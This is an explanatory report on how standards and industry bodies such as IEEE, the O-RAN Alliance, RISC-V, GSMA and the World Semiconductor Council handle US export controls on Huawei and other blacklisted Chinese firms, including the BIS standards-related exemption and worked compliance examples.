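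The regulations had not changed, but IEEE now held that editing and peer review fell under the exemption for published information because the papers were being prepared for publication. Huawei staff still could not join closed technical discussions. IEEE explained that an open meeting had to be intended for everyone interested and technically qualified, charge no more than a reasonable share of its costs, and let people take notes.

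IEEE also applied the restrictions to subsidiaries that the US government had not listed, but only in groups where companies hold the votes, because the parent could direct the subsidiary's vote. Employees of these subsidiaries faced no restrictions in groups where people take part as individuals. The 2019 listing named only foreign affiliates, so it did not cover Futurewei, Huawei's US subsidiary. In its 2025 letter, the House Select Committee on the CCP complained that a Futurewei engineer was leading several IEEE projects on Ethernet, the standard for wired networks.

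### Nokia's pause in the O-RAN Alliance

Two years later, a European company stopped work because of the Chinese members of the O-RAN Alliance, an industry body registered in Germany. The alliance writes specifications that let operators combine radio equipment from different suppliers in one mobile network. Many American politicians liked the idea because it promised alternatives to Huawei, which was not a member. But China Mobile was a founder, and the consultancy Strand Consult counted 44 members that it considered state-owned or aligned with the Chinese military.

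At the end of August 2021, Nokia paused its technical work in the O-RAN Alliance because the US government had put some participants on the Entity List, according to Fierce Network's *Nokia pauses O-RAN Alliance work*. Press reports named Kindroid, Phytium and Inspur. TelecomTV's *Nokia's O-RAN Alliance caution could be contagious* clarified that only Kindroid and Phytium had just joined the Entity List, while Inspur was under a ban on American investment. Nokia is Finnish and the alliance is registered in Germany, but Nokia evidently did not expect this to protect it from US penalties.

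Nokia returned about two weeks later. The O-RAN Alliance (2021) announced that its board had changed its "participation documents and procedures" and that each participant would have to judge the changes for itself. Ericsson was satisfied too, according to Fierce Network's *Nokia resumes work with O-RAN Alliance*. The alliance did not announce the removal of any Chinese company or disclose what it had changed. TelecomTV's *Nokia gets back on the O-RAN Alliance track* found this secrecy awkward for an organization devoted to openness. The secrecy also prevents other bodies from copying the solution or checking whether it limited what Chinese members received.

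### RISC-V's move to Switzerland

RISC-V is a free, published instruction set (the basic commands that a processor can carry out). The foundation in charge of it was incorporated in Delaware, and its members in 2019 included Qualcomm, Alibaba and Huawei. That November its chief executive, Calista Redmond, told Reuters that it would move to Switzerland. She said that US rules had not yet restricted its work but that members worried politics might disrupt it. The foundation completed the move in March 2020.

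Moving to Switzerland gave RISC-V some legal protection. IEEE had told its volunteers abroad that they must follow US law in its activities because it is a New York corporation, and a Swiss association can avoid that general obligation. But an American engineer may still need a license to give a blacklisted company unpublished, controlled designs at a meeting in Switzerland. RISC-V gets stronger protection from publishing its specifications, which it could also have done from Delaware.

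These rules can still apply to European companies. In June 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security announced that Bosch, the German engineering company, would pay $36 million over shipments of sensors and car software to Huawei. Bosch had made the products abroad and shipped about $72 million worth from outside the United States between 2020 and 2024, but US rules cover some foreign products made with American technology. Bosch was selling goods, so the case is only a rough guide to what might happen to a standards body.

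Congress or the Commerce Department could also write new rules for American participants. In 2023 Mike Gallagher, who then chaired the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, called for requiring Americans to get a license before working with Chinese organizations on RISC-V. An association's Swiss address would not exempt its American members from such a requirement.

### Huawei's status in each body

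Huawei's later membership is less well documented than the events of 2019. The table gives a date for each entry because being listed on that date does not prove that Huawei was a member in December 2026.

| Body | Huawei's last reported status | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wi-Fi Alliance | Listed as a member | May 30, 2019 | Cheng and Ma |
| SD Association | Listed as a member | May 30, 2019 | Cheng and Ma |
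| JEDEC | Listed as a member | May 30, 2019 | Cheng and Ma |
| Bluetooth SIG | Listed again as a member | Late May 2019 | CGTN |
| PCI-SIG | Suspended | Late May 2019 | Cheng and Ma |
| IEEE | Staff may join and take part in open activities | June 2, 2019 | IEEE |
| O-RAN Alliance | Not a member | Late August 2021 | Fierce Network |
| RISC-V | Member | November 2019 | Reuters |

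## What does US export law allow a body with blacklisted members to share?

Under current US rules, members of an industry body can give a blacklisted company ordinary technical information without a license if they do so for a standard that the body has published or plans to publish. This exemption doesn't cover advanced technology, nor does it cover confidential information that members share for another purpose, such as warning one another about faults. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) took four attempts to arrive at these rules, from the temporary license of May 2019 to a rule of July 2024.

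### Four attempts in five years

After Huawei's listing in May 2019, American companies needed a license to share even very ordinary technology with it. BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* uses the label EAR99 for items that the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) cover but that are not on the Commerce Control List, BIS's list of controlled products. American companies can usually send EAR99 items to an unlisted Chinese company without a license. But after the listing, an American engineer who explained an unpublished EAR99 measuring technique to someone from Huawei might have made an illegal export.

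BIS's *Temporary General License* (2019) allowed dealings with Huawei that were necessary to develop 5G standards in a "duly recognized" international body. BIS gave eight examples of such bodies, including the IETF, 3GPP and the GSMA. The clause left the status of other standards work unclear, and BIS removed it that August because it considered the EAR's existing provisions sufficient, according to ANSI's *Commerce Department Extends Waiver to US Companies for Limited Business with Huawei* (2019).

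Those provisions exclude published information, but companies leave much of what they exchange while writing a standard unpublished. The law firm Wiley explained in *U.S. Commerce Department Clarifies Rules for Dealing with Huawei in Standards Setting* (2020) that some of this material might fall under the ban on exports to Huawei. The uncertainty led some American companies to hold back.

In June 2020, BIS allowed these unpublished exchanges too. Its rule *Release of "Technology" to Certain Entities on the Entity List* (2020) let Americans share two kinds of technology with Huawei and its 114 listed affiliates without a license, if they did so to develop or revise a standard in a standards organization. These were EAR99 technology and technology on the Commerce Control List for anti-terrorism reasons only, which BIS restricts mainly for countries that the US government accuses of supporting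 terrorism.

This rule solved the problem only for Huawei. Other blacklisted companies attended some of the same meetings, so an American engineer could discuss a draft with Huawei but might need a license if one of those companies was also present. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chipmakers, asked BIS to treat all listed companies equally (SIA, 2020). ANSI (2020) agreed and noted that the rule didn't cover software, although some standards bodies exchange source code and work on encryption.

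BIS granted most of this in September 2022. Its *Authorization of Certain "Items" to Entities on the Entity List* (2022) extended the permission to other listed companies and added low-level software and some cryptographic items. It also defined the activity that qualified, where the 2020 rule had defined the organizations. But members now had to intend to publish the resulting standard, which the 2020 rule had not required.

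BIS described the 2022 rule as covering everyone on the Entity List, but the rule lifted only the license requirement under one section of the regulations, the usual basis for a listing. Since June 2020, BIS had added more than 400 entities whose listings also cited other sections. Some companies not on the Entity List also faced restrictions as military users. Members therefore had to keep checking which participants were restricted and under which section. The 2022 wording also left it unclear whether the permission continued after a standard was published, when most product testing takes place.

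In July 2024, BIS removed qualifying releases from the EAR altogether (BIS 2024). It no longer matters which list a participant is on or why, so members don't need to screen one another before sharing something that qualifies. BIS also clarified that work on an already published standard qualifies. It dropped the condition that compliance with the standard be voluntary, because governments sometimes make standards mandatory, as with international aircraft standards.

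### The test in section 734.10(b)

The exemption covers technology and software released for a "standards-related activity". Such activities include developing, issuing, revising, interpreting, implementing, maintaining or applying a standard, as well as checking whether a product follows it (conformity assessment). A standard is a document that sets out rules, guidelines or characteristics for products, or for related processes and production methods, for common and repeated use.

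The technology or software must also belong to one of three categories:

- EAR99 items
- items on the Commerce Control List for anti-terrorism reasons only
- specified items for developing, producing or using cryptographic functions

Finally, the activity must serve a standard that is already published or one that the participants intend to publish.

The cryptographic category is necessary because modern communications standards need encryption, and BIS controls much encryption technology too strictly for the other two categories to cover it. According to Wiley's *Commerce Revises Export Rules on Entity List Companies*, BIS warned when it introduced the category in 2022 that it covered only the functions needed for security in a 5G network, not the development of 5G products.

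Only the standard has to be public. Members never have to publish their simulation results, rejected proposals or test data, provided they shared them for work on that standard. This matters most to the companies that do the work, because they often have to reveal more in discussion than they want in the published standard.

Under the 2020 and 2022 rules, members did not need a license, but they still had to follow the EAR's other requirements, such as record-keeping. Since 2024, qualifying releases have been exempt from those requirements too. The exemption covers only the EAR. The State Department controls military technology, the Energy Department controls some nuclear technology, and the Treasury administers sanctions.

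### When a members-only standard counts as published

Information counts as published when it is "available to the public without restrictions upon its further dissemination", according to eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, the government's online copy of the rule. It can be published by putting it on a public website or in a public library, presenting it at a conference that interested people can generally attend, or selling it by subscription to anyone who wants it. Manuscripts that authors send to a journal's reviewers for publication also qualify, as IEEE concluded in 2019.

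Some standards organizations give the finished text only to members. The Telecommunications Industry Association, an American trade association, told BIS that it was unclear whether such standards counted as published (TIA, 2023). BIS answered in 2024 that they do if any interested member of the public can join by paying the dues, however high. Standards from a body that admits members only by invitation therefore probably don't count unless they are also available to outsiders.

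If a body excludes Chinese companies and distributes its standards only to members, it weakens its claim that the standards are published, because some of the interested public cannot get them. It could then lose the exemption for any blacklisted members it still has. Publishing the finished standards for everyone would avoid the problem.

BIS was less clear about copyright. Many organizations sell their standards and forbid buyers to copy them, and one commenter argued that this conflicts with the words "without restrictions". BIS replied that the new exemption made it unnecessary to change the definition of "published". This is circular, because the exemption depends on the standard being published. But BIS accepts paid subscriptions as publication, so it presumably doesn't think ordinary copyright disqualifies a standard.

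### Why BIS decided that sharing was safer

BIS justified both the blacklisting and the exemption on national security grounds. It argued that the danger of losing American participation in standards work "far outweighs" the risk of releasing low-level technology to listed companies. If Americans stay away, companies from other countries write the specifications, and American manufacturers have to redesign their products to follow them. The standards may also work against American interests in other ways.

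According to BIS, American companies had already stopped sharing information in international standards bodies because listed companies other than Huawei were taking part, and some standards bodies had begun to consider the United States a poor place to hold meetings. One organization told BIS that, without a broader rule, it expected its lawyers to keep it out of any meeting that a listed company might attend.

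The evidence for this is fairly weak. BIS did not say how many companies had stopped sharing, or name a meeting they had missed or a standard that had suffered. Much of its account came from comments by companies and associations that wanted looser rules. It received 22 relevant comments on the 2020 rule and nine on the 2022 rule. BIS also wrote that participants in standards work generally don't know one another's company affiliations, which is wrong for 3GPP, where proposals name the companies behind them.

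But the argument holds even if the effect is small, because the exemption mostly covers technology that American companies could already give to an unlisted Chinese company without a license. In a meeting with several Chinese members, keeping that technology from the one on the Entity List protects very little, while an American company that leaves loses its say in the whole standard.

### Warnings about security flaws

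Some organizations wanted BIS to go further. One said that when its exchanges fell outside the definition of standards work, it lost the chance to receive urgent information about cyber incidents and vulnerabilities. Another warned that large blacklisted companies might not disclose flaws they found if they could not take part. Others asked BIS to cover discussions of industry trends and "emerging issues", which many standards organizations hold alongside their technical work.

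BIS agreed that limits on sharing could harm security, but its exemption has no separate provision for vulnerabilities or emerging issues. Members can rely on it only if the exchange is part of work on a standard. Discussing a flaw in a published wireless protocol in order to correct the protocol probably qualifies, but circulating details of a flaw in one company's server so that others can defend themselves probably doesn't.

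Huawei has a narrow permission of its own, which began as the clause on security flaws in the 2019 temporary license. Before that license expired in August 2020, BIS asked whether to keep it. Thirteen companies and trade associations supported keeping it, and some argued that a network is only as secure as its weakest part and that Huawei has to help fix its own equipment. Twelve individuals and anonymous commenters, all highly critical of Huawei, wanted BIS to end the license immediately. BIS's *Addition of Huawei Non-U.S. Affiliates to the Entity List* (2020) let the license lapse but made the provision on security flaws permanent.

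That permission covers flaws in items that Huawei or its listed affiliates own, possess or control, according to White & Case's *BIS Issues Rules on the Scope of Entity List Restrictions*. It applies only to research needed to keep existing networks and equipment secure. An American researcher can therefore report a flaw in a Huawei router, but a security forum can't rely on the permission to send Huawei every confidential warning it circulates. The permission did not cover other blacklisted companies.

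### Three releases to a blacklisted member

Suppose an American company belongs to a body that writes standards for network routers, and a Chinese member is on the Entity List. The American company wants to share a draft test method, a fault report and a way of making an advanced chip.

The draft test method describes how to measure heat from a router's power supply. The technique is EAR99, and the body intends to publish the finished method on its website. The company can send the draft to the Chinese member without a license. It can also answer questions and share its trial measurements if these are EAR99 too. The exemption depends on what the participants intend when they share the information, so the release should still qualify if the body later abandons the project. The body would be wise to record at the start that it plans to publish the method.

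The fault report explains why one of the company's power supplies keeps failing, with details of the circuit. It goes only to members, who must keep it confidential. The technology is again EAR99, so the report meets the condition about the type of technology. But the company is sharing it to help other manufacturers avoid the same fault, not for a standard, and a confidential report doesn't count as published. The company therefore needs a license to send it to the listed Chinese member, though an unlisted Chinese member could probably receive it without one.

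The company could share the report with a working group under the exemption if the group needed it to revise the body's published safety standard for power supplies. Alternatively, the company could leave out the circuit details and say only that a model has failed. Such a notice may fall outside the EAR, which control "technology", broadly meaning information needed to develop, make or use a product. But it would be much less useful to an engineer trying to prevent the next failure.

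The company also needs a license to share its method of making an advanced chip. Here the purpose qualifies, because the company offers the method at a meeting about a standard that the body will publish. But BIS controls this technology for national security reasons, which puts it outside all three categories. The company would probably need a license to share it with an unlisted Chinese member as well.

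The company could avoid the license by publishing the technique publicly, because the separate exclusion for published information generally covers unclassified technology however advanced it is. But the company would lose a trade secret.

### What has changed since 2024

BIS issued the July 2024 rule as an "interim final rule", which took effect immediately while the public could still comment on it. BIS doesn't appear to have issued a final version. The Linux Foundation's *The EAR and "Standards-Related Activities"*, a guide for open-source developers, describes the 2024 rule as the most recent. The regulations on BIS's website in August 2026 still included the exemption.

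BIS can narrow the exemption without rewriting it by moving a technology from EAR99 to a stricter category. That technology then no longer qualifies, even in the middle of a standards project. In November 2026 BIS tightened its controls on the design and manufacture of advanced chips, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Bodies that write chip standards therefore have to check the current chip controls as well as section 734.10(b).

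The affiliates rule could cause wider disruption. In September 2025 BIS extended the Entity List's restrictions to any company at least 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by listed companies (BIS, 2025). The rule adds listed owners' stakes together, so a joint venture owned 30% by one listed company and 25% by another would face the restrictions even though neither controls it. Owners on the US list of military users or on certain sanctions lists also count, according to Arnold & Porter's *DOC Suspends Enforcement of the Affiliates Rule for One Year* (2025).

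The rule was in force for about six weeks. The US government suspended it on November 10, 2025, as part of a trade deal in which China suspended new export controls on rare earths (Squire Patton Boggs, *BIS Issues One Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion*). During the suspension, a listing automatically covers a company's branches but not its separate subsidiaries.

BIS extended the suspension to January 10, 2027, and said it would consider public comments on the rule in later rulemaking. According to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026), China also extended its suspension of export controls on 16 American entities for two months, and its commerce ministry linked the extension to the latest trade talks.

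If the affiliates rule returns, it won't affect releases that qualify for the standards exemption, because those are outside the EAR whoever receives them. But members of a body that shares confidential fault reports would have to find out who owns each Chinese member, and keep checking as shares change hands.

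## How does the mobile industry's GSMA hold American and Chinese members together?

GSMA, the trade association for mobile operators, keeps American and Chinese members mainly because operators need one another's networks and because US restrictions on Chinese companies haven't required it to expel anyone. Its members also share little of the unpublished technology that export rules restrict. When members disagreed about Huawei in 2019, GSMA argued the European operators' case and acknowledged that the Americans took a different view. GSMA also earns much of its income from trade shows where Huawei is a large customer, which is another reason to avoid a split, though probably not the main one.

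### Members, votes and board seats

The GSMA is a Swiss association with its seat in Zurich, according to its articles of association (GSMA, 2018), and has a registered office in London, according to a privacy notice (GSMA, 2026). In November 2025 it had 1,176 members, including operators, phone makers and equipment suppliers (GSMA, *Annual Report 2025*, 2026). China Tower, which owns 2.1 million tower sites, joined in June 2026.

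GSMA's *AA.41* (2026) limits voting in the general assembly to operators and government telecoms administrations, so suppliers such as Huawei and ZTE have no vote. Suppliers also cannot sit on the board. Huawei was an associate member in 2019, according to BusinessLIVE's *Telecoms industry calls for Europe-wide network testing regime* (2019).

Operators' votes depend on their dues, which depend on their size. A group with more than 300 million mobile connections or $50 billion in annual revenue has 550 votes, the maximum, while the smallest operators have two. China's three state-owned operators qualify for the maximum by connections, and AT&T and Verizon qualify by revenue, so China Mobile has the same number of votes as AT&T even though it has about a billion customers.

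GSMA's board for 2025 and 2026 has representatives of 25 operators, plus the director general, who has no vote. China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom hold three of the seats, and AT&T and Verizon hold two. More than half of the seats go to the largest groups, which GSMA ranks by connections and revenue. A large operator doesn't have to campaign for its place, although the sitting board has to approve the full list.

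GSMA applies these rules generously to the Chinese operators. The 2018 articles allow only one board seat per corporate group, and a group includes companies under common control. The Chinese state controls all three operators, so on a literal reading they might have to share a seat. GSMA evidently treats them as separate groups, perhaps because they compete for customers in China.

Removing a company from the board takes 71% of the votes cast, so eight operators could block a removal if all 25 voted. Gopal Vittal of India's Bharti Airtel is chair until the end of 2026, according to TelecomLead's *Airtel’s Gopal Vittal elected as Chairman of GSMA until 2026*, and the deputy chair comes from South Africa's MTN. The chair must be the most senior executive of an operator group. China Mobile and China Telecom send executive vice-presidents and AT&T sends its strategy chief, so none of the three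 could be chair.

### What operators need from one another

When a Verizon customer lands in Shanghai, a Chinese network has to recognize the phone, check with Verizon that the customer may use the service, and later charge Verizon for it. GSMA's members agree on technical documents and contract templates for this, so each pair of operators doesn't have to work out its own. The group that handles these wholesale agreements is GSMA's largest, with 723 member companies.

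GSMA also issues type allocation codes, the first eight digits of every phone's 15-digit identity number, which identify the phone's model. It allocated more than 15,000 of these codes in a year. Operators use them to see what a phone can do, and they share a GSMA registry that helps them block stolen phones. If Chinese manufacturers left this system, foreign networks would have trouble recognizing their phones.

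Chinese companies have become more active in GSMA's certification programs. One program tests the security of eSIMs, the built-in chips that replace removable SIM cards. Six of the 11 companies that have completed or are undergoing this certification are Chinese.

This work rarely requires American and Chinese operators to trust one another with secrets. GSMA's *Antitrust Policy* (2025) bars competitors from exchanging information such as future prices, business strategy and launch dates. Members must send GSMA's staff anything that might be sensitive, and the staff decide how to handle it. American and Chinese operators mostly serve different countries, so they have less to hide from each other than two chipmakers would.

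### US and European restrictions since 2019

Several governments have restricted Chinese operators or suppliers since 2019. Most of the American measures came from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telecoms.

| Date | Measure | Legal effect on GSMA membership |
|---|---|---|
| May 2019 | The FCC denied China Mobile's American subsidiary a license | None: it concerned international service to and from the US |
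| May 2019 | The Commerce Department put Huawei on the Entity List | No bar on membership, but limits on the technology other members could share with Huawei |
| July 2020 | Britain ordered operators to remove Huawei's 5G equipment by the end of 2027 | None: it concerned equipment in British networks |
| November 2020 to January 2021 | The US barred Americans from investing in the three Chinese operators, and the New York Stock Exchange delisted them | None: it concerned securities |
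| October 2021 and January 2022 | The FCC revoked the licenses of China Telecom's and China Unicom's American subsidiaries | None: it concerned service in the US |
| November 2022 | The FCC banned approvals of new Huawei and ZTE telecoms equipment | None: it concerned sales in the US |
| October 2025 | The FCC voted to refuse new devices containing parts from companies on its security list | None: it concerned sales in the US |
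| January 2026 | The European Commission proposed making mobile operators phase out equipment from high-risk suppliers | None so far: it is a proposal about network equipment |

AT&T could therefore stay on GSMA's board with China Mobile after the American government barred Americans from buying China Mobile's shares. Of the American restrictions, the Entity List came closest to affecting GSMA's work, because some of its groups write technical specifications. But the standards exemption now covers much of that work.

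GSMA's Swiss seat gives it only limited protection from US law because the company that runs its trade shows, GSMA Ltd, is American. GSMA Ltd was a Georgia corporation until it converted to a Delaware one in 2023, according to the tax filing in Siviq's *Gsma Limited*. If the US Treasury imposed full blocking sanctions on a Chinese operator, GSMA Ltd could no longer sell that operator a stand.

The US Department of Justice conducted an antitrust investigation into how GSMA had developed a specification for eSIMs. It concluded that the process was "deeply flawed" and helped competitors coordinate anticompetitively. GSMA proposed new procedures and asked the department to review them.

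GSMA could also act against a member without an order from any government. Its 2018 articles let it end a membership immediately if GSMA "cannot reasonably be expected" to let the membership continue. Its current regulations give examples, including violations of trade sanctions and other government restrictions that could harm GSMA's reputation or operations. Management can suspend a member on suspicion alone. GSMA could at least have tried to use these broad clauses against a blacklisted supplier, so its rules don't explain why Chinese companies have stayed.

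GSMA's latest annual report lists geopolitical instability among nine principal risks because it could affect the association's governance, its events and how members take part. TechCentral reported in March 2026 that GSMA had warned geopolitics could split global mobile standards.

### The disagreement over Huawei

In early 2019 the European Commission was considering a de facto ban on Huawei's 5G equipment. GSMA's director general, Mats Granryd, wrote to members proposing that the board discuss the matter at its February meeting in Barcelona, according to *Mobile network operators body GSMA considers crisis meeting over Huawei* (Busvine, Barzic and Knolle, 2019). Deutsche Telekom had said a ban would delay its 5G plans by two years. GSMA said only that the agenda "has not been agreed yet", according to Capacity's *Mobile industry to discuss Huawei crisis at MWC board meeting*.

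On February 14, before the board met, the GSMA publicly asked European policymakers for a "fact-based and risk-based approach", without naming Huawei (GSMA 2019). It argued that disrupting the supply of equipment would raise costs, delay 5G by years and possibly endanger the existing 4G networks on which operators were building 5G. It also wrote that operators and some government agencies had tested equipment for years without finding evidence of wrongdoing. It recommended a common European system of testing and certification instead of a ban.

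GSMA ended the statement by noting that it did not reflect every member's views, and linked to a statement from CTIA, the trade association for American operators. CTIA said GSMA "does not represent the views of all wireless operators or all regions" and called for a secure supply chain that reflected national security concerns. AT&T and Verizon belonged to both associations. GSMA replied that its statement had concerned Europe and did not represent the views of all its members worldwide.

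This let GSMA campaign for its European members without making the Americans endorse the campaign, so neither group had to leave. But it also meant GSMA couldn't claim to speak for the whole mobile industry on the security question governments cared about most.

The board's rules also help keep disagreements private. Board discussions are confidential, and when the board votes in writing, GSMA keeps no record of how each director voted. Outsiders therefore can't easily tell how the American and Chinese directors treat each other's concerns.

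### How NESAS tests a supplier

GSMA's idea for the testing system was to extend its two-stage Network Equipment Security Assurance Scheme (NESAS), which it had developed with 3GPP.

The first is an audit of how the supplier develops and maintains its products, including how it controls changes to its code and fixes vulnerabilities. GSMA appoints a pool of auditors and the supplier selects one, according to GSMA's *Network Equipment Security Assurance Scheme* (2020). The auditor writes a report and a summary of the results.

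In the second stage, a laboratory tests a specific product against 3GPP's security specifications. It might check whether a base station rejects malformed messages or leaves unnecessary connections open. The laboratory also looks for evidence that the supplier built the product using the processes the auditor approved. The supplier can show the resulting report to operators and governments. Laboratories need accreditation under ISO 17025, the international standard for testing laboratories, but the supplier again chooses which one to use, according to GSMA. Slides from GSMA (2023) describe the scheme as "accepted and funded by industry".

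Ericsson, Huawei, Nokia and ZTE all passed the audit in 2020, according to TechRadar's *Huawei passes first phase of GSMA 5G security tests*. Huawei could then advertise that it had met the same requirements as its European rivals, though passing the audit didn't mean that any product had passed its tests.

NESAS gives operators useful evidence about careless engineering. It can't show what a supplier would do if its government ordered it to help with spying, because the supplier could pass every test and add something harmful in a later software update. American officials emphasized this danger. In Munich in February 2019, Vice President Mike Pence said Huawei had to turn over data to China's security officials. Yang Jiechi, a member of China's Politburo, replied that Chinese law did not require companies to collect intelligence, a disagreement that laboratory tests can't settle.

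Britain had already tried more thorough testing. Since 2010, a center funded by Huawei and supervised by British officials had examined the company's code. In March 2019 the center's oversight board reported serious engineering defects and said it could give only limited assurance about the risk to national security. British officials did not blame the Chinese state for the defects. Britain's decision in 2020 to remove Huawei had a different cause. New US sanctions were cutting the company off from chips, and British officials expected it to turn to substitutes that would be harder to check.

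European governments agreed in January 2020 to consider a supplier's ties to its home government as well as the quality of its products. Germany valued NESAS but found it insufficient. Its cybersecurity agency introduced a national certification program based on NESAS in 2022, but in 2024 the government reached an agreement with operators to remove Huawei's and ZTE's components from the core of their 5G networks by the end of 2026.

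### Does Chinese money shape GSMA's positions?

Critics suspect that GSMA defended Huawei because Huawei is a good customer. In *GSMA set for crisis meeting at MWC over Huawei bans* (2019), the trade journalist Jamie Davies pointed to Huawei's "astronomically large stands" at GSMA's events and wrote that withdrawing support would be a brave move. Commsrisk, a news site about telecoms risk, made a similar point about NESAS, noting that Huawei was a major sponsor of GSMA.

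GSMA depends on its events. For every £1 that operators paid in membership fees in 2025, it raised £10 from other sources, and it lists reliance on events first among its principal risks. Its events company's revenue fell from $229 million in 2019 to $128 million in 2020, when GSMA canceled its Barcelona congress because of the pandemic. According to Commsrisk, GSMA cut a fifth of its staff that year. The events company's tax filing doesn't show how much each exhibitor paid, so it is hard to say what losing Huawei would have cost. The 2025 congress had more than 2,900 exhibitors, sponsors and partners, but the largest stands presumably bring in far more than the average one.

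GSMA has also lobbied alongside Huawei. In GSMA's *Time for Europe to show it is serious about 5G*, its European members joined Huawei and Samsung in asking ministers to loosen proposed technical limits on the use of some 5G frequencies. But Samsung is Korean, and the operators wanted those frequencies for themselves, so the request did not serve only Chinese interests.

Operators' own interests are enough to explain GSMA's position in 2019. Many European operators had Huawei equipment in their networks and would have had to pay to replace it under a ban. Deutsche Telekom, Vodafone and BT, which bought from Huawei but did not depend on its spending at trade shows, each gave warnings too. Granryd's explanation was that operators "live from scale" and need suppliers that compete with one another (Busvine, 2019, *Telecoms industry sees need to tighten network security, regardless of Huawei*).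 GSMA would probably have opposed a ban even if Huawei had never rented a stand. Huawei's money may still have affected how firmly GSMA argued, or which facts it emphasized.

The events also tie the Americans to GSMA. In 2022, three years after CTIA publicly contradicted GSMA, the events company paid CTIA about $1.5 million for event management. The two associations were still partners in GSMA's Las Vegas show in 2025.

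GSMA's need for this income doesn't alone explain its stability. The events company paid nothing to its parent in 2020 or 2021, yet neither the American nor the Chinese operators left. This is an imperfect test because everyone expected the shows to return. But the operators still needed roaming and common phone identifiers during those years, which better explains why they stayed.

That need has held American and Chinese members together only because the law has allowed it. The Wi-Fi Alliance and the SD Association also had commercial reasons to keep Huawei fully involved in 2019, but they restricted it within days when they thought US rules required it. GSMA has not faced an order to exclude one of its large Chinese operators. If it did, its American members and its American events company would have to comply, however much they valued roaming in China.

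## What do American and Chinese chip associations still agree on?

The American and Chinese chip associations still agree on tariffs, customs rules, patents and pollution. They put this in writing every year through the World Semiconductor Council, a group of six regional trade associations. They are making little progress on subsidies, and their joint statements for 2025 and 2026 leave out export controls, the subject that divides the two industries most. Leaving them out has probably helped the council last. Its structure also helps. Companies take part through their associations, so the council has no blacklisted company to suspend.

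### A council that grew out of a trade fight with Japan

The United States once made some of the same complaints about Japan that it now makes about China. Japanese chipmakers had captured much of the American market, while foreign companies sold very little in Japan. American officials accused Japan of unfair competition and threatened economic war, according to the Russian trade journal Электроника: Наука, Технология, Бизнес (2006). In 1986 the two countries signed a chip trade pact.

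That arrangement ended in 1996, and the council grew out of a new US-Japan agreement that year, according to the Semiconductor Industry Association's *The World Semiconductor Council* (2016). Chipmaking had become too global for two countries to manage, so the American and Japanese industries agreed to set up a wider body, according to the Japanese electronics association JEITA's notice *第30回世界半導体会議（WSC）の開催結果について* (2026). European and Korean companies joined them at the first meeting, in Hawaii in April 1997.

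According to USTR, which negotiates US trade agreements, an association may join the council only if its government has abolished chip tariffs or promised to abolish them quickly. Few industry bodies make membership depend on what a government does.

The council can't lower a tariff or end a subsidy itself, so it asks governments to act. A steering committee meets in February, and in May company leaders usually approve a joint statement that includes requests to their governments. In the autumn, officials from the six regions consider the requests at the Governments/Authorities Meeting on Semiconductors (GAMS). According to JEITA, the industry does further work on anything the officials send back. The cycle takes a lot of staff time. The autumn round in Japan in 2018 involved more than 20 meetings, by JEITA's count.

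### How China joined and Taiwan's association changed its name

In 1998 the council offered associate membership to the Chinese and Taiwanese associations if both governments formally committed to abolishing chip tariffs, according to Semiconductor Digest's *WSC opens membership to Taiwan and China* (1998). Taiwan's association was a member by 2003, but China's took longer to join.

Talks with the Chinese association began in 2001, according to *Group set to join world council* (Liu, 2006), and soon ran into a dispute over tax. Under a policy from 2000, China capped the effective value-added tax on its own chipmakers at 3%, while imported chips were taxed at the full 17%. The council and the American association complained in 2003. The Chinese side disputed the size of the advantage, but China scrapped the policy in 2004.

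American chipmakers also worried that China was building too many factories. Liu reported that they asked their government to restrict exports of chipmaking equipment to China. So part of the American industry wanted export limits before the Chinese association joined, though for commercial rather than national security reasons.

In May 2006 the council announced that it wanted the Chinese association as a member but first needed the Chinese government's support, according to Semiconductor Digest. On June 15 the two sides signed a memorandum inviting the association to apply. The government had not yet given its approval, and Semiconductor Digest (2006) reported only an application, although UPI's *China now official member of chip council* (2006) described China as already a member. By May 2007 China had its own delegation at the council's meeting.

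China's entry raised the question of what to call Taiwan, which Beijing claims as its territory. An announcement on CSRwire (2003) and the World Semiconductor Council's *第9回「世界半導体会議（WSC）」共同声明* (2005) used the Taiwanese association's own name, the Taiwan Semiconductor Industry Association. The council's *第11回 世界半導体会議（WSC） 共同声明* (2007), which included China, called it the association in "Chinese Taipei", the name under which Taiwanese athletes compete at the Olympics. The timing suggests that the new name was one of the conditions of China's entry.

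The council also refers to "regions", and its meeting for officials is open to "authorities" as well as governments, so Taiwanese officials can attend without anyone having to call them a government.

In return, Taiwan's chipmakers continued to participate fully in the council's work. They have hosted a council meeting in Taipei, chaired by the head of a Taiwanese chip company. JEITA's report on the meeting gave the location as Taipei, "Republic of China", Taiwan's official name for itself, but identified the host as Chinese Taipei's association. Evidently the compromise applies to the council's documents but not to what members publish themselves.

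### Qingdao in 2025 and Geneva in 2026

The council's two latest joint statements (World Semiconductor Council, 2025, 2026) cover mostly the same subjects in similar language, despite changes in who was in charge.

| | Qingdao, May 2025 | Geneva, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chair | Nanxiang Chen, Yangtze Memory | Erik Rein, Bosch |
| Head of Chinese delegation | Nanxiang Chen, Yangtze Memory | Li Wei, China Key System |
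| Head of US delegation | David Goeckeler, SanDisk | Lisa Su, AMD |
| Subsidy reviews | Agenda for a workshop that November | No sign of a workshop in 2026 |
| Duty-free data transfers | Warning that the agreement might lapse | Call to restore it |
| Export controls | No mention | No mention |

The US government put Yangtze Memory, a flash memory maker, on the Entity List in December 2022. Two and a half years later, Yangtze Memory's chairman presided over a meeting where the head of SanDisk, a direct competitor, led the Americans. The chief executive of SMIC, another Chinese chipmaker, chaired an earlier council meeting in Hangzhou, according to JEITA. The US government added SMIC to the list afterwards, in 2020.

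US export rules allowed this because discussing tariffs and combined statistics needn't involve any restricted technology. The council can comply more easily than JEDEC, whose members see unfinished technical standards.

The chair of the Geneva meeting came from Bosch, and the US government announced a penalty against the company over shipments to Huawei that same month. The statement does not mention the penalty.

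Antitrust lawyers sat through both meetings. The delegations included leaders of companies that compete in memory chips, and a conversation about how many factories to build could easily have turned into an illegal agreement to limit supply.

Government representatives and ambassadors from the six regions attended the Geneva meeting, joined a panel on chip policy and had lunch with the company leaders, according to JEITA. The head of the World Trade Organization (WTO) gave a speech.

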